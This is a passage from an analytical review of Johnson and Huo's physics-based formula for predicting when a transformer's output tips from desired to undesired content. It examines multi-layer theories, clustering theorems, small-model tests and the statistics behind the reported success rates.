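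Vectors from trained models have much larger uncertainties than these. Johnson and Huo represent each basin by the average of six phrases. When they resampled the phrases, the 95 per cent confidence intervals included zero for many combinations of model and prompt. They attribute this to the small number of phrases and rely on the sign being the same across models. They also treat a prediction that is off by one step as within the expected accuracy. Small errors have less effect on whether a tip is immediate, delayed or absent, except near a boundary between these outcomes.

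### How truth enters the theory

The algebra has no term for truth, so truth matters only when somebody uses it to decide which outputs to call B and which to call D. Johnson and Huo give "non-woke" and "woke" content as another possible pair. In a later paper, they checked their labels by having three commercial chatbots sort the same outputs using the same definitions, and all three agreed with the manual labels. This shows that people and chatbots can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the model's vectors separate true statements from false ones.

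This hardly matters for questions such as the shape of the Earth, which has two well-known answers, each with typical phrases that anyone could list in advance. Court citations are harder to sort because a real one and an invented one have the same form and may differ only in a name or a number. Anyone who could already tell them apart would not need a forecast. Johnson and Huo suggest that a legal assistant could take its desired basin from case law and its undesired one from records of lawyers' misconduct. But a newly invented citation might well lie closer to the case law, because it imitates case law.

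Repetition is a further difficulty. In ABBBDDD, one repeated symbol gives way to another, so the "good" part of the output is already a loop. The first paper's example of bad output is "EVIL" over and over. Huo and Johnson reply that a larger vocabulary allows longer cycles, in which other words break up the repetition, and that GOOD and EVIL can each stand for a whole class of words. This makes the output more lifelike, but the derivation adds up identical copies of B, while each sentence of a correct answer makes a new point and has a different vector from the last. Unless these sentences can all be treated as one B, the algebra describes only how one loop replaces another. Treating them that way may be a good approximation, but checking it would require measurements on real answers.

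### The case for starting with one head

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* refers to the single head's "massive over-simplifications" and treats it as a limiting case of a larger theory. Johnson and Huo defend the single-head approach by noting that transformers differ in size, training data and safeguards, yet all of them sometimes go from good output to bad. They infer that a theory of tipping can begin with the attention head, which all transformers share. In the *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper, they compare this to the way a solid's transparency emerges from processes at the scale of its atoms, and add that a switch in one head could pull others along with it.

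This is a reasonable way to begin. The model of a magnet with up-or-down spins leaves out nearly everything about iron and still explains why heating destroys its magnetization. But transformers share more than attention. They also learn from human text by predicting the next token, and they take their own output as input when generating text. Any of these shared features could cause a shared failure. The comparison with solids also gives a reason for caution. Diamond is transparent and graphite is opaque, though both consist of carbon atoms, because the atoms bond differently. Similarly, a head that tips by itself might not tip in combination with others.

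The theory does make one unusual claim that could vindicate it, which is that good output itself brings on the bad, since every B pushes the head toward D. Researchers could take an answer that goes wrong at a known point, replace some of the earlier correct sentences with neutral text of the same length, and let the model continue. The error should come later if the formula is right, but the replacement should make little difference if the cause is the length of the text or a gap in the model's knowledge. Researchers could also use the model's output matrix to check whether D's lead climbs steadily over the preceding sentences, as it does in the example, or appears all at once when the model reaches a fact it doesn't know. Another test would be to look for similar tipping in language models built without attention, which would point to a different cause.

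## Theories that extend the argument to many layers

A trained model passes the output of each attention head through further layers, so a sudden shift in one head could vanish, move or grow before it affects the text. Huo and Johnson have published two theories of how this happens. One tracks how much of the prompt is preserved through the layers, and the other tracks how groups of token vectors merge and split. Mathematicians have also independently proved theorems about the effects of depth in simplified stacks of attention layers.

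### How the prompt survives many layers

The argument of *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* starts from the residual stream, where each layer adds its result to the old vector. Each layer therefore offers two options, keeping the vector and mixing in others, and multiplying out $\ell$ layers gives $2^\ell$ terms. For a stack of attention layers with one head each, the whole computation is an ordered product:

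$$\mathcal{U}(\ell) = \mathcal{T}_\ell \prod_{t=1}^{\ell}\left[\,\mathbb{I} + \big(H^{(t)}\big)^{\mathsf T} \otimes W_V^{(t)}\right]$$

The identity $\mathbb{I}$ leaves a layer's input unchanged, $H^{(t)}$ holds the attention weights of layer $t$, $W_V^{(t)}$ is its value matrix, and $\mathcal{T}_\ell$ keeps the layers in order. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) had already used this expansion to split such networks into paths that either go through one head or skip ahead at each layer. It counts every head separately, so GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion.

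The product is exact only without layer normalization and MLPs. It also requires the attention weights of every layer, which depend on the text and all earlier layers. Finding those weights means running the network, so the product alone cannot predict what the network will compute.

To get a tipping condition, Huo and Johnson simplify further. They use one head per layer, leave out position, set the trained matrices to the identity, and take a text that consists of one prompt vector A followed by B's. Every position then holds a mixture of A and B. The coefficients of this mixture add up to $2^t$ after $t$ layers, because each layer adds an average to what was already there. If $L_{1n}^{(t)}$ is the coefficient of A at position $n$, D takes the lead when A's share at the latest position falls to

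$$\frac{L^{(t)}_{1(n^*+1)}}{2^t} = \frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)}$$

The right-hand side is the same threshold as for a single head, 0.209 in the ABBBD example, and it doesn't change with depth. Only the surviving share does. Writing $m_n^{(t)}$ for that share, each layer changes it according to

$$m_n^{(t)} = \tfrac12\Big(m_n^{(t-1)} + \sum_{j\le n} H_{jn}^{(t)}\, m_j^{(t-1)}\Big)$$

The table applies this rule to the ABBBD vectors, without scaling the dot products.

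| Layers | A's share after one B | After two | After three | B's before the first D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.094 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.2088 | 0.159 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.335 | 0.234 | 0.186 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 3 |

To four digits, the threshold is 0.2089, so the two-layer stack tips after two B's by a narrow margin. A single layer now tips sooner than the bare head, which produced three B's, because the residual connection adds another copy of the latest B and halves A's share. That explains why the residual connection alone moved the tipping point to the second token in Johnson and Huo's one-block simulation.

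More layers then delay the tip. The paper's explanation is that each layer adds more of A to every position, but this is incomplete because the sum of all the coefficients doubles at the same time. A's share of that sum rises because earlier positions hold more of the prompt than the latest one does, so averaging over them restores some of it to the latest position.

The delay stops growing after three layers. Without normalization, the vectors roughly double in length at each layer, so their dot products roughly quadruple, and the softmax soon makes each position attend almost entirely to itself. Huo and Johnson find that about five layers are enough to determine the tipping point in stacks of up to 20.

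Normalization can reverse this. If it rescales the vectors at each layer to undo the growth, attention can stay spread out, A's share keeps rising with depth, and the tipping point moves later without limit. So the same toy stack tips after a fixed number of steps or practically never, depending on normalization, which the exact derivation leaves out. MLPs can also write content into the residual stream that isn't a mixture of A and B, and then A's share no longer determines the output.

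The threshold $n^*$ is also harder to calculate than with the one-head formula. It appears inside the attention weights, so solving for it requires computing those weights layer by layer. The paper reports 19 correct classifications out of 21 for open models, but these are based on the sign of a dot product, so they don't test the predicted decline in the prompt's share.

### Experiments that take GPT-2 apart

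To test whether attention alone can produce a tip, Huo and Johnson compared the output of the full GPT-2 with that of two reduced versions, one without the MLPs and one without both the MLPs and normalization. In their example, all three fell into repetition, though the words differed. Removing components can change when the tip occurs.

This shows that attention and residual connections can produce such a tip by themselves, but it is weaker evidence about what causes tips in the intact model. Training fitted GPT-2's attention weights to work alongside the MLPs, so removing the MLPs damages the model and may well make it repeat itself for reasons that don't apply to the intact model.

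A larger experiment used 360 prompts, 60 from each of six sentence patterns, and measured how widely the last prompt token spreads its attention. For a token at position $q$ the measure is

$$S = -\frac{1}{\log q}\sum_{k\le q} H_{kq}\log H_{kq}$$

The entropy is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1 if every token gets the same. Huo and Johnson first averaged the heads in each layer, giving more weight to those with larger output matrices. In the full GPT-2, the entropy fell toward the low end with depth, except at the last layer. It did the same in the attention-only version, but stayed near the high end when they removed the MLPs and kept normalization. The entropy fell similarly in Pythia-160M and the larger GPT-2 models, which have 24, 36 and 48 layers.

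The toy stack also ends up with low entropy, because its vectors keep growing longer, which sharpens attention. GPT-2 normalizes its vectors before computing attention, and Huo and Johnson attribute its low entropy to the trained matrices and the MLPs instead. The shared low entropy is therefore weak evidence that the toy stack's mechanism operates in GPT-2.

They also made every token attend only to itself in one layer at a time, let the model write 60 tokens, and compared the lengths of the repeating cycles with those of the intact model. Changing a low-entropy layer made the least difference, while changing a high-entropy layer often reduced the output to a single repeated token. In this model, widely spread attention seems to protect against the simplest loops, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that attention "snaps" because it has spread too thin.

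Depth may explain part of the result, though. The high-entropy layers are mostly early ones, and damage to an early layer affects all the layers after it. Low entropy also doesn't show which token gets the attention. The change would barely affect either a layer whose tokens mostly attend to themselves or one whose attention goes to a token that contributes little.

### Fusion and fission through the layers

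Huo and Johnson's other theory is named after animal groups that keep merging and splitting. Its first version appeared in *Multispin Physics*, where Johnson and Huo passed the vectors A, B, C and D through a simulated ten-layer stack with residual connections, normalization and non-identity matrices. A, B and D drew closer together, while C moved away from all three. Bad content that starts far from the prompt could therefore end up near it in the last layer and compete with the good content there.

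For larger numbers of tokens they link any two whose vectors are closer than some cutoff, and they treat layers as steps in time during which links form and break. If fission is rare, all tokens are of one kind and the average dot product $F$ stays constant, their formula for the fraction $G$ of tokens in the largest cluster after $L$ layers reduces to

$$G = 1 - e^{-2FLG/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. For small $L$ the only solution is zero. Past the layer $L_c \approx N/2F$, a second solution appears and the cluster grows rapidly, much as a random network suddenly becomes connected once its nodes have one link each on average. The general version, with many kinds of token, comes from Burgers' equation, which physicists use to describe shock waves in fluids.

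Johnson and Huo infer that the largest commercial models are the most likely to amplify tips, because they have the most layers. But in the formula, $L_c$ is also proportional to the number of tokens, so a text ten times as long needs ten times as many layers unless the dot products grow too. Moreover, a cluster that contains everything doesn't favour D over B. The inference is also hard to reconcile with the later threshold theory, in which extra layers delay the tip.

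In *Fusion-fission*, Johnson and Huo turned to measurements on a trained model. They define $C$ as the average residual-stream vector of all the tokens in the conversation so far, and B and D are again averages over sample phrases. Their order parameter is

$$x = C\cdot(D-B)$$

A positive $x$ means that D comes first, just as A·D > A·B did for a single head. The forecast of $n^*$ is still the one-head formula, with $C$ in place of A and vectors from a late layer. (Updating $C$ after every turn gives the version that Johnson and Huo relate to Stanford's chat logs.)

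They tracked these quantities through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The text had 65 tokens: five from a question about whether the Earth is flat, 31 from phrases for the desired answer and 29 from phrases for the undesired one. They linked two tokens if the cosine of the angle between their vectors was at least 0.90.

| Layer | Tokens in the largest cluster |
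|---|---|
| Input | 12 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 8 | 31 |
| 17 to 28 | 65 |
| 35 | 15 |

While all 65 tokens formed one cluster, the distance between B and D grew from 59 to 81 per cent of its eventual peak. The order parameter $x$ was close to zero at the input and briefly negative in the first few layers. It then rose steadily from layer 3 and reached 405 times its early size by layer 35. Across three contested prompts, it grew by a factor of 327 to 405. For a control question about the capital of France, it grew by a factor of only 25 and turned negative in the middle layers, toward Paris.

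Johnson and Huo conclude that the model "holds both possible answers simultaneously" before it chooses. The clusters are poor evidence for this because the researchers had put both answers into the text. A large component shared by all the vectors would also push every cosine similarity toward 1, whatever the tokens meant.

The order parameter avoids the problem of mixed answers, because Johnson and Huo computed its B and D from phrases they ran separately. Its growth is harder to interpret, because the starting value is close to zero, which inflates any ratio, and some of the growth may again come only from the vectors getting longer. The gap between the contested prompts and the control is better evidence, since longer vectors should affect both. But the comparison relies on a single factual question, which differs from the contested prompts in subject as well as in how contested it is.

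The measurement also concerns a different shift from the one in ABBBD, where good output later turns bad. A positive $x$ at the end of the prompt predicts that the answer will be bad from the start, so the rise in $x$ through the layers describes how the model arrives at a single answer. Johnson and Huo argue that the model would give the desired answer if it had to answer at layer 2, but checking this would require decoding text from that layer.

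It isn't clear what the axis from B to D represents, either. Johnson and Huo compared it with a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.04 for the France question but 0.38 to 0.65 for the prompts about the flat Earth, vaccines and hurting people. The axis may therefore partly reflect how sensitive a subject is.

### What mathematicians have proved about clustering

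Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet study attention in a similar spirit, but they prove theorems about idealized models instead of forecasting particular outputs. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, gives an overview of the results. He treats each token as a particle on a sphere and the layers as continuous time $t$. The particles attract one another according to

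$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}^{\perp}\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_k e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the attention average, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it weights close matches. The projection $P^\perp$ keeps each particle on the sphere, standing in for normalization. The basic model has one head, no MLPs and no trained matrices. It applies the same rule at every depth, and each token attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

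The central theorem is that in three or more dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point from almost any starting positions. Attention averages its inputs, and repeated averaging shrinks the differences between them.

However, convergence can take an extremely long time. In *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024) proved that if the tokens start in tight, well-separated groups, each group shrinks almost to a point while the groups stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with $\beta$. In their simulation with five tokens and $\beta = 4$, two groups had formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. Such groups are metastable in the same sense as a magnet that still points up after the field has flipped to point down. When $\beta$ is very large, the groups merge in abrupt steps with long pauses in between. Mathematicians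 have proved this sudden change, but it happens from one layer to another.

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) relaxes the earlier assumptions. It lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as GPT-style models do. When the value matrix is the identity, all tokens converge to the position of the first token, whatever the query and key matrices are. Karagodin and colleagues seldom see this final collapse in simulations, and they consider the metastable clusters more relevant to networks of realistic depth.

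They also conjectured that, with a more general value matrix, the tokens would settle at two opposite points along the direction that the matrix stretches most. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved this in November for symmetric value matrices with fixed axes and a positive largest eigenvalue, even if the weights change with depth. They also showed that the conjecture is generally false if the largest eigenvalue is zero or negative.

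Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026) found in *Homogenized Transformers* that clustering can arise even when each layer and head has its own random weights. Real networks also have different weights in every layer, but those weights are strictly independent only before training.

Dong and colleagues' theorem concerns rank collapse, in which all the token vectors become identical. In a stack of pure attention layers, without residual connections or MLPs, the remaining difference between tokens is roughly cubed at each layer once it is small. A difference of 0.1 could shrink to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. Residual connections can stop this because they create a path that skips every layer and leaves the tokens unchanged, and MLPs can slow it down.

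Dong and colleagues proved only that some choices of weights avoid collapse, such as setting the value matrices to zero. This is consistent with Rigollet's theorem, in which tokens collapse despite a residual connection, because Rigollet's basic model fixes the weights at values that always pull tokens together.

The speed of clustering depends on where normalization acts. In a simplified case where all pairs of tokens are equally similar, Rigollet reports that their remaining dissimilarity shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ if normalization follows attention, but only like $1/t^2$ if it comes before, as in GPT and Llama models. Ignoring constant factors, the dissimilarity at time 10 would be about two billionths in the first case and one hundredth in the second. Some clustering also appears in trained models. In the 48-layer version of the language model ALBERT that he uses, the token vectors become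 steadily more alike with depth. But ALBERT is a favourable case for the theory because it reuses one set of weights in every layer, much as the basic theory assumes.

Rigollet's overview also includes a phase transition in the strict sense, which becomes sharp as the number of tokens $n$ goes to infinity. Suppose every pair of tokens has similarity $\rho$ and the sharpness of attention grows with the length of the text as $\beta = \gamma\log n$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, each token attends almost equally to all the others, and a single layer makes all their outputs point the same way. Above that value, each token attends mainly to itself and the similarities don't change. The first case gives "spreading thin" a precise meaning, but it makes the tokens indistinguishable rather than switching the model to false output. Several long-context systems, including Qwen, already scale attention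 with $\log n$ to avoid this loss of distinction between tokens.

### What depth implies about the text and its truth

These theorems all hold the tokens fixed and let depth increase. A sudden shift in the output, however, happens as the model adds tokens, running all its layers again for each one. A cluster that forms abruptly at layer 20 may form there for every token of the answer, in which case there is no sudden shift in the text.

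Still, the causal theorems have consequences for output in the limit. Karagodin and colleagues proved that, in their model, every vector ends up where the first token started. The final vector at the latest position is then always the same, so greedy decoding repeats one token forever and the output never tips. Huo and Johnson's toy stack behaves the same way when attention stays spread out, because A comes to dominate every position.

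In the two-cluster result of Nguyen and colleagues, the final vector can point in either of two opposite directions, so greedy decoding could switch between two tokens when a new token lands in the opposite cluster from the one before it. Of the proved results, this comes closest to a contest between B and D. But the theorem does not specify when a switch would happen as the text grows, and it applies to infinitely deep networks. Huo and Johnson's approach has the advantage of a finite number of layers, although their threshold depends on simplifications at least as severe.

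The value matrix determines the two directions in the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, and it can stretch a direction that has nothing to do with accuracy. Clustering could cause errors indirectly, by erasing distinctions that an answer depends on. If a model's vectors for questions about France and Peru became nearly identical, the model would give both countries the same capital, and at least one answer would be wrong. Such an error would normally appear at the first word of the answer, not after a run of correct output.

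## Tests of the formula on small open models

In February 2026, Johnson and Huo published *Competition for attention*, their first systematic test of the formula on complete language models. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from OpenAI, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M from EleutherAI, and OPT-125M and OPT-350M from Meta. All six are base models, trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants. The largest has 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Johnson and Huo wanted models small enough to run on a phone with no internet connection, where no company's filter can check the output.

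### How the test worked

They asked each model four questions. Three were contested questions about whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The fourth, about the capital of France, was a control for which the formula should not predict a tip. With six models, this gave 18 contested cases and six controls.

For each question, Johnson and Huo wrote six phrases for the desired basin, such as "Earth is round", and six for the undesired one. They ran every phrase through the model, averaged its token vectors at the second-to-last layer, and averaged the six results to get B or D. The question itself gave the vector A in the same way. They then calculated

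$$\Delta = A\cdot D - A\cdot B$$

and divided it by the largest dot product among the three vectors, to make models comparable. A positive value means that the question matches the undesired basin better than the desired one. They used the second-to-last layer because the formula's attention step stands in for the last one.

| Question | Models with a positive value | Range across the six models |
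|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | 6 of 6 | 0.017 to 0.031 |
| Are vaccines dangerous? | 6 of 6 | 0.010 to 0.040 |
| Is it fun to hurt people? | 3 of 6 | −0.006 to 0.020 |
| What is the capital of France? (control) | indeterminate | −0.005 to 0.011 |

Johnson and Huo give a p-value of 0.031 for each of the first two rows, which is the chance that six fair coins all land the same way up, $2\times(1/2)^6$. This treats the six models as independent, but they come in pairs from three developers, and all of them processed the same question and phrases. Counting each developer once would give $2\times(1/2)^3$, or 0.25. The agreement shows that different models arrange these vectors in a similar way, which they might do whether or not any of them tips, so it is not yet evidence about their output.

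Shared words could produce the same pattern. "Is the Earth flat?" contains the word "flat", which also appears in phrases for the undesired answer but not in "Earth is round" or "The Earth is a sphere". The France question includes neither the right city nor a wrong one. Johnson and Huo partly answer this objection, because vectors from the first layer, where word overlap ought to matter most, gave wrong predictions. They take that result as evidence that the formula depends on meanings the model has learned. Still, later layers keep much of the information about the words themselves. Asking "Is the Earth round?" would be an easy check. If Δ turned negative, the wording of the question would explain much of the result.

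The control also isn't clearly separate from the contested questions. For the France question, Δ reaches 0.011 in one model, slightly above the lowest value for vaccines, 0.010. Johnson and Huo call the control indeterminate because its confidence interval includes zero. But the intervals also include zero for most pairs of model and question, so by that standard most of the 18 contested cases would be indeterminate too.

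### What 16 of 18 and 15 of 16 compare

A revised version of the paper adds a comparison with text the models wrote. Each model used greedy decoding to produce 300 tokens after each of the four questions, and Johnson and Huo measured the outcome in two ways.

For the token-level measure, Johnson and Huo recomputed A as the model added tokens and recorded the first step at which A matched D at least as well as it matched B. This doesn't involve reading the text. For the sentence-level measure, they split the 24 texts into 704 sentences and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, label each one. A sentence counted as B if it was correct and on topic, and as D if it was incorrect, off topic, harmful or degenerate. Human labels for the same sentences agreed perfectly, which Johnson and Huo attribute to the texts being short and unambiguous. The sentence-level measure is the number of complete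 sentences before the first D.

In 16 of the 18 cases, the token-level measure and the sentence labels agreed on D. This figure mainly compares two ways of observing what happened, so it is not a count of correct forecasts. It does support an assumption the theory depends on, that the vectors track what a reader would call bad output. The other figure, 15 of 16, is for whether the undesired output comes immediately or after a delay, and it leaves out two cases near the boundary. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the predicted number of steps, $n^*$, which was the novel part of the formula.

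In 13 of the 18 cases the tip was immediate, so a rule that always answers "immediate" scores 13 without any calculation. The published p-values ignore this and treat each case as a coin flip. On that assumption, 16 or more matches out of 18 would have a probability of 0.0007. If each case instead has a 72 per cent chance of matching, which is the base rate, the probability is about 0.09. (Johnson and Huo don't give this calculation.)

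The base rate for the 15 of 16 result depends on which two cases were left out. If both were immediate tips, always answering "immediate" would score 11 of 16, and a method with that accuracy would get 15 or more right with probability 0.02. If neither was, always answering "immediate" would score 13 of 16, and the probability would be 0.17. All these probabilities treat the cases as independent, but the models are related and there were only three questions, so the evidence is weaker than these probabilities imply.

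Leaving out cases near the boundary is reasonable. Johnson and Huo argue that a value near zero is a useful warning that the formula can't give a clear prediction, and an alarm on a phone could give no forecast in such cases. But the rule for leaving cases out has to be fixed before anyone knows the outcomes. The first version of the paper put three models near the boundary for the question about hurting people, whereas the count of 15 out of 16 leaves out two cases.

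The immediate tips also provide little evidence about the most interesting claim, that good output itself brings on the bad, because testing it requires output that starts well and then changes. At most five of the 18 cases can have done so, and perhaps fewer, because the sentence-level measure also allows for texts in which no D sentence ever appears. Five cases are too few to show that the formula can distinguish short delays from long ones.

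The label D, for undesired output, covers sentences that are false, off-topic, harmful or repetitive. Small base models often drift off topic or get stuck in a loop when they write 300 tokens under greedy decoding. A model that wrote "The Earth is round" twenty times could receive a D without having written anything false. So the formula could pass this test perfectly and still predict only repetition or drift. All 704 sentences already have labels, and sorting the D's by type would show how many of the tips were into confabulation.

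### The forecast of a delay on vaccines

The first version of the paper gives predicted step counts for GPT-2. For the flat Earth question, the formula gave 1 and the observed value was 0, which Johnson and Huo count as consistent. For the vaccine question, the formula gave 4, and GPT-2 did write safe text before its output turned harmful. This looks like the paper's best success, because the formula predicted a delay.

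It doesn't follow from the theory, though. To calculate the counts, Johnson and Huo rescaled all vectors to length 1, which makes B·B equal to 1. They also report that the exponential factor changes the result by less than 1 per cent. For a single prompt vector, what remains is

$$n^* \approx \frac{A\cdot D - A\cdot B}{1 - B\cdot D}$$

The denominator is positive whenever B and D differ, so the count can be positive only if A·D is larger than A·B. But if the prompt favours D, the head outputs D immediately, so there is no run of B's to count. And when the vectors have equal length, a run of B's can never make the head switch to D.

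The expression also gives a larger $n^*$, and so a later tip, the more strongly the question leans toward D. This contradicts the original derivation, in which such a lean makes the tip come sooner. Restoring the vectors' actual lengths doesn't fix this example. GPT-2's Δ for vaccines is 0.038, higher than any model's value for the flat Earth, so an immediate tip should have been more certain. If GPT-2 began with safe text, the one-head mechanism's prediction was wrong in this case, and the count of 4 matched the output for some other reason.

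Johnson and Huo mention both conventions and argue that rescaled and unscaled vectors give the same direction except very close to the boundary. That is probably true of the direction, but the length of a delay depends on the denominator, where the choice of convention matters a great deal. The derivation requires B·D to exceed B·B for a delayed tip. They report that the lengths of the vectors vary by 2 to 6 per cent. If D were 5 per cent longer than B, a delayed tip would be possible only if the angle between them were under about 18 degrees. Averages of phrases on the same subject may well be that close, and a table of B·B and B·D for each model would show whether the condition holds.

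### How much the forecast already knows

The revised version uses unscaled dot products and makes the calculation after the model has written one token. This could repair the vaccine case, since a first token that leans toward B might change the sign of Δ. It also changes what the formula forecasts, because in 13 of the 18 cases the tip comes at the very start, so the model has already begun the output in question before the calculation. A fair comparison would be a program that guesses from the first token alone.

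The objection mostly doesn't apply to delayed tips. One token matters little when the warning arrives several sentences ahead, but few of the cases are delayed.

A second overlap is more serious, because the token-level outcome uses the same B, D and layer as the forecast. If the forecast and the first step of the outcome also average over the same tokens, they are the same calculation and will agree on every immediate case regardless of the text. Some cases disagree, so the two can't be identical throughout, but their agreement is partly built in. Only the sentence labels are not computed from the vectors. The natural test would compare a forecast made from the question alone with the sentence labels, and score the predicted number of good sentences as well as the category.

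Johnson and Huo also repeated the calculation of Δ with separately written code and different phrases, and they obtained the same signs. A programming error or a lucky choice of phrases is therefore less likely. The repeat doesn't address the overlap, because it involved only the vectors, not the output.

### The results of July and October

*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, dated 29 July 2026, reports 19 correct classifications out of 21. It adds Pythia-12B, which is about 30 times the size of the largest model in the February test, and again uses three contested subjects. The forecast is the sign of $C\cdot(D-B)$, where $C$ is averaged over the prompt and one generated token. The outcome is the token-level measure, with its built-in overlap.

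Huo and Johnson point out that they fitted nothing to the individual models. This is a strength, because a classifier trained on labelled answers can reach 19 of 21 just by having enough adjustable numbers. Here the only choices were the phrases, the layer and the way of averaging. They also name class imbalance, dependence between cases and sensitivity to the phrases as caveats.

The effect of the imbalance depends on how many of the 21 cases tipped immediately. If the six original models behaved as they did in February, always answering "immediate" would be right in 13 to 16 of the 21 cases, or 62 to 76 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 19 of 21 is 70 to 99 per cent, which overlaps that range.

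Live Science, in *Physicists develop early warning system that predicts when an AI is about to go rogue*, reported that Johnson and Huo had published a study in the journal Patterns on 8 October 2026. The Spanish news agency Europa Press, in *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), reported that the formula was correct in 18 of 19 cases, from seven models made by three companies.

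The Patterns paper appears to be the journal version of the February one. The press accounts describe the same concern about phones that run models offline and the same experiment with the order of questions. The numbers also fit, since adding three correct cases from a seventh model to the 15 of 16 gives 18 of 19. Adding three to the 16 of 18 gives 19 of 21, although those two scores compare different things.

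| Published | Models | Score | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6 | 16 of 18 | token-level measure with sentence labels, on D |
| February 2026 | 6 | 15 of 16 | immediate or delayed, without two cases near the boundary |
| July 2026 | 7 | 19 of 21 | forecast after one token with the token-level measure |
| October 2026 | 7 | 18 of 19 | forecast with observed tipping, according to press reports |

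These results are therefore most likely different ways of scoring one small set of cases, which the seventh model enlarged by three, rather than three or four successful replications. A rule with no physics in it also gets most of the cases right, which a reader could not tell from "18 of 19" alone.

### The order of the questions

In the experiment that Johnson found most unsettling, which was not scored, he and Huo asked the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two different orders. Europa Press reports that the model gave undesirable answers to every question in one order and acceptable answers to every question in the other. The February paper shows similar reversals in GPT-2, where the answers depended on earlier questions about the shape of the Earth.

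The formula allows for this, because everything earlier in the conversation adds terms to the numerator. But nearly every theory of language models allows for it too, because any language model conditions its output on the earlier text. The numerator is also a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so two conversations that contain exactly the same earlier text in a different order should have the same $n^*$. The order can matter only because different text precedes each question, or because a full model gives a word a different vector in a different position.

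In a better experiment, researchers could write out the same questions and answers in two orders, place the same new question after both, and compare the model's answers. If the answers differed, the one-head formula, which leaves out position, could account for the difference only through changes in the vectors, which Johnson and Huo could measure.

### An outside test on GPT-2's attention heads

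Two materials physicists, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), independently tested the underlying spin picture by examining all 144 attention heads of GPT-2. Physical Review E published their paper, *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, in 2026.

They wrote 20 short prompts and chose a right and a wrong next word for each. After "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is", for instance, the right word is "Berlin" and the wrong one is "Rome". They calculated a context vector for every head, using the model's trained query, key, value and output matrices. The dot product of this vector with the difference between the two words' embeddings gave the head's predicted preference. They compared this prediction with the difference between the two words' scores in the full model.

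The most predictive head was head 5 in layer 3, counting from zero. Across the 20 prompts, its predicted preference had a correlation of about −0.70 with the model's actual preference, which accounts for 48 per cent of the variance. The correlation was negative because the head tended to lean away from the right word when the model as a whole leaned toward it. Bhattacharjee and Lee explain that the head identifies the right word internally and that its output matrix then reverses the preference. This is odd support for a theory in which the head's preference determines the output.

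They also picked this head because it had the strongest correlation of the 144 heads. With 20 prompts, the probability that any one head would show a correlation this strong by chance is less than 0.001. But if the heads were independent and none had a real connection with the output, at least one of them would show such a correlation about one time in ten. Testing the same head on a second set of prompts would show whether the correlation is real.

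Bhattacharjee and Lee also fed the prompt's raw embeddings directly into each head. When GPT-2 runs, a head in layer 3 receives vectors that earlier layers have already changed, so the calculated preference isn't the one the head actually contributes.

To test for causation, Bhattacharjee and Lee switched off individual heads on the prompt "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". The intact model wrongly preferred "omnivores" to "herbivores" by 0.85. Switching off the predictive head raised this to 0.88, while switching off a control head, which had predicted little across the prompts, raised it to 1.72. They conclude that the experiments confirm a causal link, but on this prompt the head chosen by the theory had little effect, and much less than the control head. Elsewhere they conclude, more convincingly, that the output emerges from many heads, some reinforcing and some counteracting each other.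 This makes it harder to see how one "effective" head could represent the whole model, although a suitable average over heads might still do so.

Even a perfect result would leave the tipping formula untested, because the formula also predicts what happens as copies of B accumulate in the text, and each prompt gives only one preference at one step. The same method could be extended to test this by adding increasing amounts of desired output to each prompt and checking whether the heads' preferences drift toward D at the predicted rate.

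### Gap cooling

Johnson and Huo used a GPT-2 benchmark to test gap cooling (their proposal for preventing tips) and a scheme for adjusting the sampling temperature during a response. They report that both helped, but the main text of *Multispin Physics* doesn't quantify the improvement.

It isn't entirely clear what gap cooling changes. In *Multispin Physics*, it widens the gap between the two highest scores, which requires only the scores. In *The physics of AI hallucination*, Hunter (2025) describes it as increasing the distance between accurate and inaccurate content in the model's embedding space, and presents this as a possible fix. That would require altering the model's vectors and knowing which content is accurate.

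If the program widens only the gap between the scores for the next token, greedy decoding gives the same output, because the leading token stays in the lead. D would still take over at the same step. With random sampling, a wider gap makes the runner-up less likely, as a lower temperature would. In the ABBBD example at temperature 0.01, tripling the gap after two B's cuts the chance of an early D from 29 to 6 per cent. One step later, D has the lead, and tripling the gap raises its chance from 59 to 75 per cent.

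This version of gap cooling could therefore prevent errors from unlucky draws, but not the deterministic tip that the formula describes. A better benchmark score would then be evidence that less random sampling helps, rather than evidence for the theory. Comparing gap cooling with an ordinary reduction in temperature would separate the two explanations. To delay the deterministic tip, a program would have to change the context vector, as Johnson and Huo also suggest, for example by adding text that pulls it away from D. The formula predicts how long the delay should be.

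The February paper also proposes an alarm. A phone could store B and D for each subject and compare them with the text during a conversation. The paper estimates that this would take far less computation than running the model, which is plausible. But a single harmless question about France isn't enough to measure how often the alarm would go off when nothing is wrong.

### From base models to assistants

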